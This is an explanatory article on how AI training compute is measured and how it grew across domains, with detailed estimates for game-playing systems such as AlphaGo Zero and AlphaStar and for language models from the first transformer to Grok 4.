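# Growth of AI training compute by application domain, from games to language and biology

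## How training compute and its growth are measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most AI models today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs batches of examples through the network and changes the parameters slightly after each batch. Every step requires arithmetic, so the total number of operations can be used to compare the training of models as different as a Go program and a translation system.

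Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of AI models, lists the training compute of a University of Montreal image-recognition network published in May 2010 as 3.5e14 operations (3.5 times 10 to the power 14). The largest entry in the same list is Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, at 5.0e26 operations, more than a trillion times as much. The list ends in September 2025, so it does not include models from 2026.

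Growth on this scale was uneven across domains, meaning the kinds of task or data that models are built for, such as language, vision, games and biology. The size of the differences depends partly on how people measure growth.

### Units and growth rates

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is an amount of work, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Many chips fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which *Estimation*, a part of Epoch AI's database documentation, counts as two FLOP. It doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, even though it takes fewer resources. Some papers instead use the petaflop-day, which is about 1e20 FLOP.

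Because the figures are so far apart, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They state growth in three interchangeable ways. If compute multiplies by *g* each year, then

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g* ≈ 3.61 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

For *g* = 5, the logarithm is 0.70 and the doubling time is 3.61 ÷ 0.70, or about 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives this rate for the largest language models since 2020. Small differences in *g* matter over long periods. Over ten years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about one million, and fivefold annual growth multiplies it by almost ten million.

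### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, and outsiders can't always estimate it. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database have a training compute figure, according to *Records*, a guide to the database's fields. When the developer hasn't published a figure, estimators mostly rely on two methods.

One is to count the operations. In the forward pass, an example goes through the network and produces an output, at a cost of one multiplication and one addition per connection. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this second pass costs about twice as much as the first: for each layer the computer needs one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs,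 and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six. In a dense transformer, the standard design for language models in which every parameter is active on every input, the number of connections is close to the number of parameters. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

where an example is a token, a word or piece of a word. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens once. The formula gives 6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP.

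The shortcut is less useful outside language. A convolutional network, the usual type of image-recognition model in the 2010s, applies the same parameters at many positions in an image. Its connections therefore far outnumber its parameters, and the estimator has to add up the compute layer by layer. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its parts, so only those parts count towards the compute estimate.

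The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, its 2020 model for generating images pixel by pixel, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. To estimate the training compute, Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real run achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP.

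Half of those inputs are assumptions, so Epoch AI's estimators prefer to count operations when they have the details. Utilisation in large distributed runs is typically 30–50%, but the published values Epoch AI collected range from 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

Estimates of training compute based on chip-hours and on counting operations agree fairly well where both are possible. For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7e23 FLOP from Meta's reported 1.72 million chip-hours, about 8% below the operation count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the gaps between domains, which are several orders of magnitude.

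Neither method works when a company discloses almost nothing. In such cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for well-documented models, then uses them to infer the undocumented model's compute from its scores. This is the weakest kind of estimate, because a developer with unusually efficient methods will seem to have used more compute than it did.

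### What the total includes

Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as all the compute used to produce it, including the training of any pretrained model used as a component. The part spent on that earlier model is inherited compute. For example, Epoch AI lists InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, at 3.2e23 FLOP. It lists GPT-3 itself at 3.1e23 FLOP, so nearly all of InstructGPT's compute is inherited. A small team that adapts somebody else's large model can therefore have a very large training compute figure in the data.

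The database does not always include a base model's training compute in the total for a model built on it. The entry for SPHINX, a 2023 model for images and text, names Llama 2 13B as its base. Yet its listed total is 3.0e22 FLOP, well below the 8.4e22 FLOP listed for the smaller Llama 2 7B, so it can't include the base model's compute. Comparing domains where most models build on language models therefore requires checking individual entries.

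Sources also differ in what compute they count. The figures usually cover only the final training run, not failed attempts or trial runs. For game-playing systems, sources disagree on whether to include the games a system plays against itself to create its data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models require developers to count synthetic data generation as well as pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

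Epoch AI also gives each record in its database a confidence grade, defined as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests. MedBERT, a medical model, is graded "Likely" because its developers reported one week of training on one chip but not the arithmetic precision, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is graded "Speculative" because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Its listed value is 2.1e25 FLOP, with an interval from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The upper end is higher than the estimate for Grok 4.

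### Notable models, frontier models and trend lines

No complete list of AI models exists, so published growth trends cover only some of them, and most use notable models. Under the current criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion. Older versions set the citation threshold at 1,000.

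The cost criterion calls for some care in studies of compute because it includes models on the basis of their size. A language model can qualify on its training budget alone, while a robot controller trained on a few chips has to be well known or set a record.

A model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, though some of Epoch AI's pages use the top five. The cut-off hardly affects the measured growth rate. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, found growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year from 2010 to May 2024 for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty.

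To get a growth rate, researchers plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fit a straight line, called a log-linear trend. A straight line means constant percentage growth, and its slope is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. The line describes an average, and individual models can be far from it. In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch AI puts at 2.2e25 FLOP. Two days later Meta and its academic partners published an audio model, MultiBand Diffusion, at 2.6e19 FLOP, almost six orders of magnitude lower.

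### The first growth rates by domain

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. In an appendix, they fitted a separate trend for each domain from 2009 to 2022. To calculate uncertainty intervals, they refitted each trend on 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for error. The table gives their doubling times and the equivalent yearly growth.

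| Domain | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 | 5.1 to 7.4 | 4.0× |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 5.7× |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 | −4.1 to 35.5 | 6.3× |
| All others | 19 | 6.8 | 5.8 to 8.2 | 3.4× |

Games have the highest estimated growth rate, but the interval around that estimate is too wide to show that they grew fastest. It runs from 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or from no growth to more than twelvefold growth. When the interval is expressed as a doubling time, one end is negative because compute shrank in some resamples. Sevilla and colleagues could not find a consistent trend in games. They suggested that the data were too sparse, that different games may amount to different domains, or that the field had not advanced as systematically as others.

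The estimates for vision and language are much firmer, but their intervals overlap, so in 2022 the evidence for faster growth in language was suggestive at best. The last row pools speech, robotics, driving, recommendation, drawing and several other domains, each with fewer than ten systems, so its estimate of 6.8 months may not describe any of them.

With samples this small, one or two systems can noticeably change the estimated growth rate. This happened even in Epoch AI's larger 2024 dataset. Training compute for frontier models since about 2018 grew by a factor of 4.2 a year when the analysis left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program, and by 3.3 when it included them.

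Selecting systems by fame also biases the sample, and adding more famous systems would not fix this. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems mainly for their citations, historical importance or record results, and used their own judgement for models from 2020 onward, which were too new to have many citations. They expected that including more obscure papers would show a shorter doubling time for recent years, because compute had been growing more slowly for the largest and most famous models than for the rest. They also had little information on unpublished commercial systems. Finally, they removed models with unusually low compute for their date, which often came from young domains such as poker and the card game Hanabi. This is reasonable for estimating an overall trend, but it excludes small systems that belong in a study of games.

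### The rate for all domains together

Growth rates for individual domains are usually compared with the rate for all notable models since 2010, which Epoch AI calculated from 428 models. Its headline figure is 4.4 times a year, a doubling time of 5.6 months. Its regression gives 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 and a doubling time of 5.4 months. The choice between the two rates makes little difference, because the lower one falls inside the interval.

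The estimated growth rate has been fairly stable as the data grew, at least since 2022. Epoch AI restates the 2022 result as 4.4 times a year and reported 4.1 times a year for the period up to May 2024. However, a series that ends in June 2020 gives only 3.2 times a year.

The overall trend is an imperfect baseline for comparing domains because the mix of models behind it changed. Of the 18 models that Epoch AI lists for 2010 to 2012, 15 are vision models. Of the 22 for 2025, 21 have a language label, sometimes alongside others, and the exception is a weather model. Some of the trend's slope comes from this shift from small image-recognition models to very large language models, so a domain that grew by less than 4.4 or 4.7 times a year may still have grown steadily.

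## Game-playing systems from DQN to AlphaStar and after

Most game-playing systems learn by reinforcement learning. The program plays, receives a reward such as points or a win, and changes its parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely. It generates its own training data by playing, which takes compute that a model trained on photographs or web pages does not need. Including that compute can raise the training total several hundredfold. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took 6.5e20 FLOP to train by a count that leaves it out, and about 3e23 by one that includes it.

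Epoch AI lists 24 notable models with a games label, published between December 2013 and January 2023. These are the main ones, with Epoch AI's current figures.

| System | Date | Game | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Dec 2013 | Atari games | 2.8e15 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | Go | 3.8e20 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Jan 2016 | Go | 1.9e21 |
| Libratus | Aug 2017 | Two-player poker | 5.5e20 |
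| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | Go | 6.5e20 |
| AlphaZero | Dec 2017 | Go, chess, shogi | 1.1e20 |
| KataGo | Feb 2019 | Go | 2.3e19 |
| Pluribus | Jul 2019 | Six-player poker | 6.6e16 |
| AlphaStar | Oct 2019 | StarCraft II | 1.1e23 |
| MuZero | Nov 2019 | Board games, Atari | 4.8e19 |
| OpenAI Five | Dec 2019 | Dota 2 | 6.7e22 |
| GOAT | Jul 2021 | Simulated 3D worlds | 2.4e22 |
| Student of Games | Dec 2021 | Chess, Go, poker, Scotland Yard | 3.7e22 |
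| DreamerV3 | Jan 2023 | Minecraft and others | 2.2e20 |

DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, using a small network that estimated the future score for each joystick action. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, followed about two years later and used roughly 680,000 times as much training compute. AlphaStar came 45 months after AlphaGo Lee and used only 58 times as much compute as it did. No later game system in the list used as much as AlphaStar.

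Some games need far less compute than others. Pluribus, Facebook's poker program, appeared three months before AlphaStar and used 1.7 million times less compute. It also used about 8,000 times less than Libratus, although it handled six players instead of two. No single growth rate describes these systems well, and the way the Go programs learned creates a further problem with their figures.

### How self-play with tree search works

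The first versions of AlphaGo learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used only self-play, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which player will win.

The program doesn't simply play the network's favourite move. It first runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of

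Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that controls exploration. Total visits is the sum of N over all moves in that position. Early in the search, the formula favours moves with a high P and a low N, and later it favours moves with a high Q. When the path reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path.

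AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it chose each move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count, which kept the games varied. After that, it played the most visited move.

Each position in a finished game became a training example with two targets. One was the set of search probabilities π, meaning the share of visits that each move received, and the other was the eventual winner z. Training adjusted the network's move probabilities p and its win estimate v to reduce

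(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The network thus learned to predict what the search would choose, and a better network made the next round of searches stronger.

The method works because the search plays much better than the network alone. DeepMind rated the finished network at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. Tree search suggests a better move at every turn. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast in which the AI researcher Eric Jang rebuilds AlphaGo contrasts this with simpler reinforcement learning for language models. There, a model may produce more than 100,000 tokens before it learns whether the answer was right, and the training has to work out which tokens helped.

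Self-play uses about 530 times as much compute per position as learning does. Producing one training position takes 1,600 network evaluations, while learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use as much compute as three evaluations.

### Two counts for AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, first for three days with a smaller network and then for about 40 days with a larger one. The usual compute estimates refer to the second run. According to Silver and colleagues, that run generated 29 million games and updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions.

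The cost of a forward pass follows from the architecture. A typical layer applies 256 filters at each of the board's 361 points, and each filter combines a 3 × 3 patch of 256 input channels. With two FLOP for each multiplication and addition, the layer costs

2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 4.3e8 FLOP

DeepMind calls this the 40-block network, counting a single convolutional layer as one block and adding 39 residual blocks of two layers each. The 78 residual layers require 3.3e10 FLOP, and the rest of the network adds less than 0.1%. The calculations below use 3.4e10, which treats all 40 blocks as residual.

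gradient updates ≈ 3.1e6 batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4e10 = 6.5e20 FLOP

self-play ≈ 29e6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.4e10 = 3.2e23 FLOP

Every input comes from DeepMind's paper except the assumed 200 moves per game. The paper gives a maximum of 722 moves, and to save compute, the program resigned 90% of clearly lost games early. If games lasted only 100 moves on average, self-play would still take 1.6e23 FLOP, about 240 times the compute used for the gradient updates.

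Other details change the total less. The large run stored evaluations of positions that could recur through a different order of moves, so some simulations needed no new network pass. But DeepMind also tested a new version of the network every 1,000 batches by playing 400 games with it, which added about 1.2 million games, or 4%, over the whole run.

Older estimates clearly included self-play. OpenAI's 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero was about 1,800 petaflop-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an Epoch AI report, named AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 1e23 FLOP. AlphaGo Master was an intermediate version that used the same training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games.

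Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20 and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20. Both figures have fallen by a factor of at least 150 since April 2024. The new figure for AlphaGo Zero matches, to two significant digits, the compute used for the gradient updates alone. Epoch AI most likely stopped counting self-play for these programs.

This is an inference. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, doesn't mention the revision, though Epoch AI also keeps notes on individual estimates in the database. The general counting rule in Epoch AI's documentation doesn't account for the compute used to create training examples. Applied as written to AlphaGo Zero, it gives 6.5e20 FLOP. A March 2026 copy of the database hosted by DataHub has a separate field for compute used to generate synthetic data, at least for frontier models. That is consistent with a policy of counting this compute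 separately from training compute, but doesn't prove that such a policy exists.

The revision also affects Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and other models, which excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from the trend as outliers. At their current values they wouldn't stand out, because Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero a year earlier.

### Other Go programs in the list

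Epoch AI's training compute figure for AlphaGo Lee, 1.9e21 FLOP, is three times its figure for AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaGo Lee was a much smaller system. Its two networks had 12 convolutional layers each, so a forward pass through one of them took about 5e9 FLOP. Gradient updates alone would reach Epoch AI's total only if DeepMind had trained on some 120 billion positions, about 20 times as many as for AlphaGo Zero. The AlphaGo Lee figure therefore probably includes more than gradient updates, and the apparent fall in compute from 2016 to 2017 probably comes from using different estimation methods for the two systems.

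DeepMind's three-day run shows how much this matters. It used 4.9 million games and 700,000 batches, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Gradient updates for its 20-block network come to about 7e19 FLOP, one twenty-seventh of the figure for AlphaGo Lee. Self-play, again at 200 moves a game, comes to about 2.5e22, or 13 times that figure. So the same result looks like either a large gain in efficiency or a victory for a bigger budget. (AlphaGo Zero did need much less hardware to play: 4 of Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, against 48 for AlphaGo Lee.)

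Epoch AI's entry for AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, also seems to leave out self-play. It lists 1.1e20 FLOP and 5,064 processors, of which DeepMind used 5,000 to generate games and only 64 to train the network. At the effective speed Epoch AI assumed for ImageGPT's V100 chips, each processor would have finished its share of that compute in about ten minutes, but the Go run took 34 hours.

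### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. The system used no tree search. Training was difficult because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat older strategies.

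DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of 12 agents that learned side by side. Three main agents, one for each StarCraft II race, trained to beat all the other agents. Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of earlier agents stayed in the league as opponents, and there were about 900 by the end.

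The available estimates of AlphaStar's compute use hardware and time. DeepMind reported that each agent trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. In the comments on *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, one estimate assumed 4.2e14 FLOP per second for each TPU and 33% utilisation:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 4.2e14 × 0.33 = 2.0e23 FLOP

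Robi Rahman, who later co-wrote the April 2024 Epoch AI report, replied that this mixed up chips and boards. The speed is for a four-chip board, so if DeepMind meant 32 chips, the total is about 6e22 FLOP. The 2024 report is consistent with this lower figure, because it found no game-playing model above 1e23 FLOP after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current figure, 1.1e23 FLOP, lies between the two estimates.

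DeepMind's description of its infrastructure may explain the difference. Each agent had 16 eight-core TPU devices that chose moves in the running games, plus a 128-core learner that updated the network. At eight cores per board, that is 32 boards per agent, which supports the original reading. Each learner had 64 chips. At 1.23e14 FLOP per second per chip and 30% utilisation, the 12 learners would have used 1.1e23 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The match could be a coincidence, but if Epoch AI calculated its figure this way, its figures for AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero both count only the learning.

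A much higher estimate, 2.4e24 FLOP, also circulated in 2019. It was based on DeepMind's announcement of an earlier version of AlphaStar, which had 600 agents by the end of a 14-day run, with 16 TPUs per agent. The calculation assumed that every agent kept training after joining, but most were frozen copies, and new agents branched off from existing ones.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the battle game Dota 2, at 6.7e22 FLOP, which equals the 770 petaflop-days that OpenAI reported. The run lasted ten months, during which OpenAI repeatedly changed the network and the game received updates. OpenAI then trained a second version, called Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun won 98% of its games against the original, and Epoch AI lists it at 1.3e22 FLOP, about a fifth as much.

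Counting self-play changes the compute figure little for either system. An agent that doesn't search runs its network once to choose an action, and learning from that action takes about three times as much computation. If training uses each action about once, playing adds about a third to the total for learning. AlphaStar's hardware was split evenly between playing and learning, so including both would at most double its compute figure.

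The trend in training compute for game-playing systems depends on whether the estimates include self-play. Counting only gradient updates, the compute of DeepMind's leading game system rose about 170-fold from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to AlphaStar in 2019. Including self-play raises the estimate for AlphaGo Zero about 500-fold, to about 3e23 FLOP, compared with about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaStar. By that count, compute for game-playing systems peaked in 2017.

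### Should self-play count as training?

Erben and colleagues argue that it should count towards the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, which uses training compute as a rough indicator of a model's capabilities. They wrote as external experts, so this is not an official position of the European Commission.

Under one proposed rule, computation counts toward a model's training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Generating an ordinary dataset meets neither condition, since other developers could reuse the data for other models.

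AlphaGo Zero is one of their case studies, although the Act's thresholds would not apply to a Go program, which is not a general-purpose model. They estimate that generating a move takes 5.4e13 FLOP and training on it takes 1e11. The search uses the current network, and its results become the targets for the next update, so self-play passes the second test. They add that the positions would be much less useful for training an entirely different model.

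An experiment in DeepMind's own paper weakens this last point. To compare network designs, Silver and colleagues trained four networks, one with AlphaGo Lee's older architecture, on a fixed set of 2 million self-play games from an earlier run. The games were good enough to train all four and to reveal differences of around 600 Elo between designs. At least the late games from a strong player can therefore be reused, much like an archive of human games.

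Counting gradient updates separately from data generation makes a Go program easier to compare with an image classifier. People produced the photographs and text that vision and language models learn from, and nobody adds their effort to the models' training compute. A Go network that learns from human games also uses almost all its training compute on gradient updates, while the full count for one that learns from its own games includes the compute used to generate them. Counting only gradient updates treats both networks alike, and the compute needed to produce good enough data can be reported as a separate figure.

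But DeepMind had to run the self-play searches, because the available human games could not have produced as strong a player. It trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on games from the KGS Go server. That network became better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version still beat it within 24 hours of training. The full count, which includes the searches, is therefore better for a history of how much compute developers used. Counting only gradient updates is more suitable for comparing how much different networks learned from their data, provided every system is counted the same way.

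The same problem now affects language models. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data, run models that grade other models' answers, and train models to reason through reinforcement learning.

### Cheaper methods and general models

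Several later systems learned to play with less compute. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, kept the AlphaZero method but used less compute for self-play. It ran a short search on most moves and a full search on a random minority, which it then used as training examples. It also learned to predict who would own each point on the board, which gave it more information from every game than the result alone. Wu reported a fifty-fold reduction in compute over comparable methods. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had trained on thousands of GPUs.

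Epoch AI's figure for KataGo, 2.3e19 FLOP, probably leaves out self-play too. Thirty V100s running for 19 days at the speed assumed for ImageGPT would perform about 1.8e21 FLOP, some 80 times as much. Counting only gradient updates also leaves out much of what KataGo improved, because shorter searches save compute during self-play.

Experiments published in 2021 measured how performance at the board game Hex depends on compute and board size. Earlier research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, had covered images and language. The Hex experiments used AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes, trained on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. For a fixed amount of compute, performance fell predictably as the board grew, so results on small boards could forecast results on larger ones. Training and search were also partly interchangeable, with ten times more training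 compute allowing about 15 times less search during play at the same strength.

DeepMind's largest later projects aimed to cover a wider range of tasks and games. GOAT learned many different tasks in computer-generated 3D worlds and was trained with 2.4e22 FLOP. Student of Games, trained with 3.7e22 FLOP, used one algorithm for games with open information, such as chess, and games with hidden information, such as poker. Both used well below AlphaStar's training compute.

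DreamerV3 used much less still, at 2.2e20 FLOP. It learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and practises on that model's predictions, so it needs less play in the actual game. Using the same settings for every task, it learned a wide range of tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

Research on Go continued on a small scale. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program trained without tree search. QZero starts without human data and learns a value for each possible move from stored games against itself. After five months of training on seven GPUs, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo. At the V100 speed used above, that training would take about 3e21 FLOP, or more if the GPUs were newer. This is close to the figure listed for AlphaGo Lee, but QZero's total includes self-play.

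Other recent game agents are built on models that developers trained mainly for other purposes. An early step was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, a 4.0e21 FLOP model that played Atari games, held conversations and controlled a robot arm. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in commercial 3D games such as No Man's Sky. It takes the screen image as input and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Most of its training compute went into training Gemini, and Google has not published compute figures for either model.

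Some language models can play commercial games without being trained on them. In February 2025 Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red from screenshots, with added software for memory and button presses, and winning three of the game's eight badges. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a similar but more helpful set of tools. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3e25 FLOP, 300 times its estimate for AlphaStar, although AlphaStar played StarCraft II better than 99.8% of ranked human players. Almost none of the language model's compute went into learning to play games, so little can be inferred from its total about how much compute a game requires.

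## How language models took over the largest training runs

Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017 with a translation model that took 7.4e18 FLOP to train. Four months later DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, whose gradient updates alone took almost 90 times as much compute. The largest language model on record by July 2025, Grok 4, took 5.0e26 FLOP to train, about 68 million times as much as the first transformer. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the models in between.

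| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | Jun 2017 | 7.4e18 |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | Jun 2018 | 1.8e19 |
| BERT-Large | Google | Oct 2018 | 2.8e20 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Feb 2019 | 1.9e21 |
| T5-11B | Google | Oct 2019 | 3.3e22 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1e23 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5e24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0e25 |
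| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5e26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0e26 |

Training compute grew about 42,000-fold in the three years from the first transformer to GPT-3, then about 1,600-fold, or 4.2 times a year, in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

The early growth looks faster than it was because the first transformer was small even for its time. Google's translation system GNMT had used 6.6e21 FLOP in September 2016, about 890 times as much as that transformer. The next language model in Epoch AI's list to exceed GNMT was Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019. The transformer was appealing partly because it translated better than older designs after much less training. The very large runs came later, when developers had reason to expect that more compute would produce better models.

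### What made larger runs possible

GNMT was a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Its internal state after each word depends on its state after the previous one, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many chips are available. A transformer processes all the positions in a passage at once. For each position it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys at other positions and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

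output = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of one query. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables, which GPUs and TPUs do efficiently. In models such as GPT-3, a mask hides later words from each position during training, so one pass over 1,000 words yields 1,000 predictions to learn from. The layers still run one after another, but GPT-3 has only 96, however long the text is.

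Such runs also need a lot of data. Most image classifiers of the 2010s learned from pictures that people had labelled, and GNMT learned from pairs of translated sentences. A model that predicts the next word needs no labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer, so developers could train on web pages and books in bulk. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, puts its training compute at 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3.2e23 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, has 2.3 times as many parameters but trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, 52 times as many. So most of the 120-fold increase in compute between the two came from extra text.

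Developers also needed some assurance that an expensive run would work. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, based on many smaller runs. They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and found that with the best choice of model size it followed

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, reported that training with ten times as much compute lowers a language model's loss by about 11%. This small gain held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could test a method in small runs and forecast the result at full scale. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 four months later. By 2023, it could predict GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

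The 2020 scaling laws implied that most extra compute should go into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text.

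Larger training runs produced better language models. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the models' improvement over the decade to 2024 to increases in scale. Language models also had a market. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar attracted a lot of publicity, but OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough outside estimates of training costs, which were $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

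The transformer probably made the later training runs practical but probably doesn't fully explain why they happened in language. The largest language and vision models used similar amounts of training compute until 2020, after which language models used more. Epoch AI attributes this change to the transformer's success. However, Google ran a very large training job on a recurrent network, GNMT, and vision researchers also adopted transformers in 2020.

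### The 2024 analysis of catching up

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4 to 12.2. That is more than twice the annual growth factor of 4.1 for all notable models since 2010.

A single straight line fitted to the training compute of the ten largest language models at each date gives growth of 10.0 times a year, but a line with one bend fits better. The bend falls in June 2020, just after GPT-3, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. After the bend, growth slows to 5.0 times a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3).

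Epoch AI tentatively interprets this as catching up. While language models used far less training compute than the largest systems in other fields, their developers could scale them quickly by matching the hardware and budgets already used elsewhere. Once language models were the largest systems, further growth depended on how fast companies could add chips and money. If that is right, growth in their training compute should have slowed to about the pace of the frontier as a whole, and the estimates are consistent with this.

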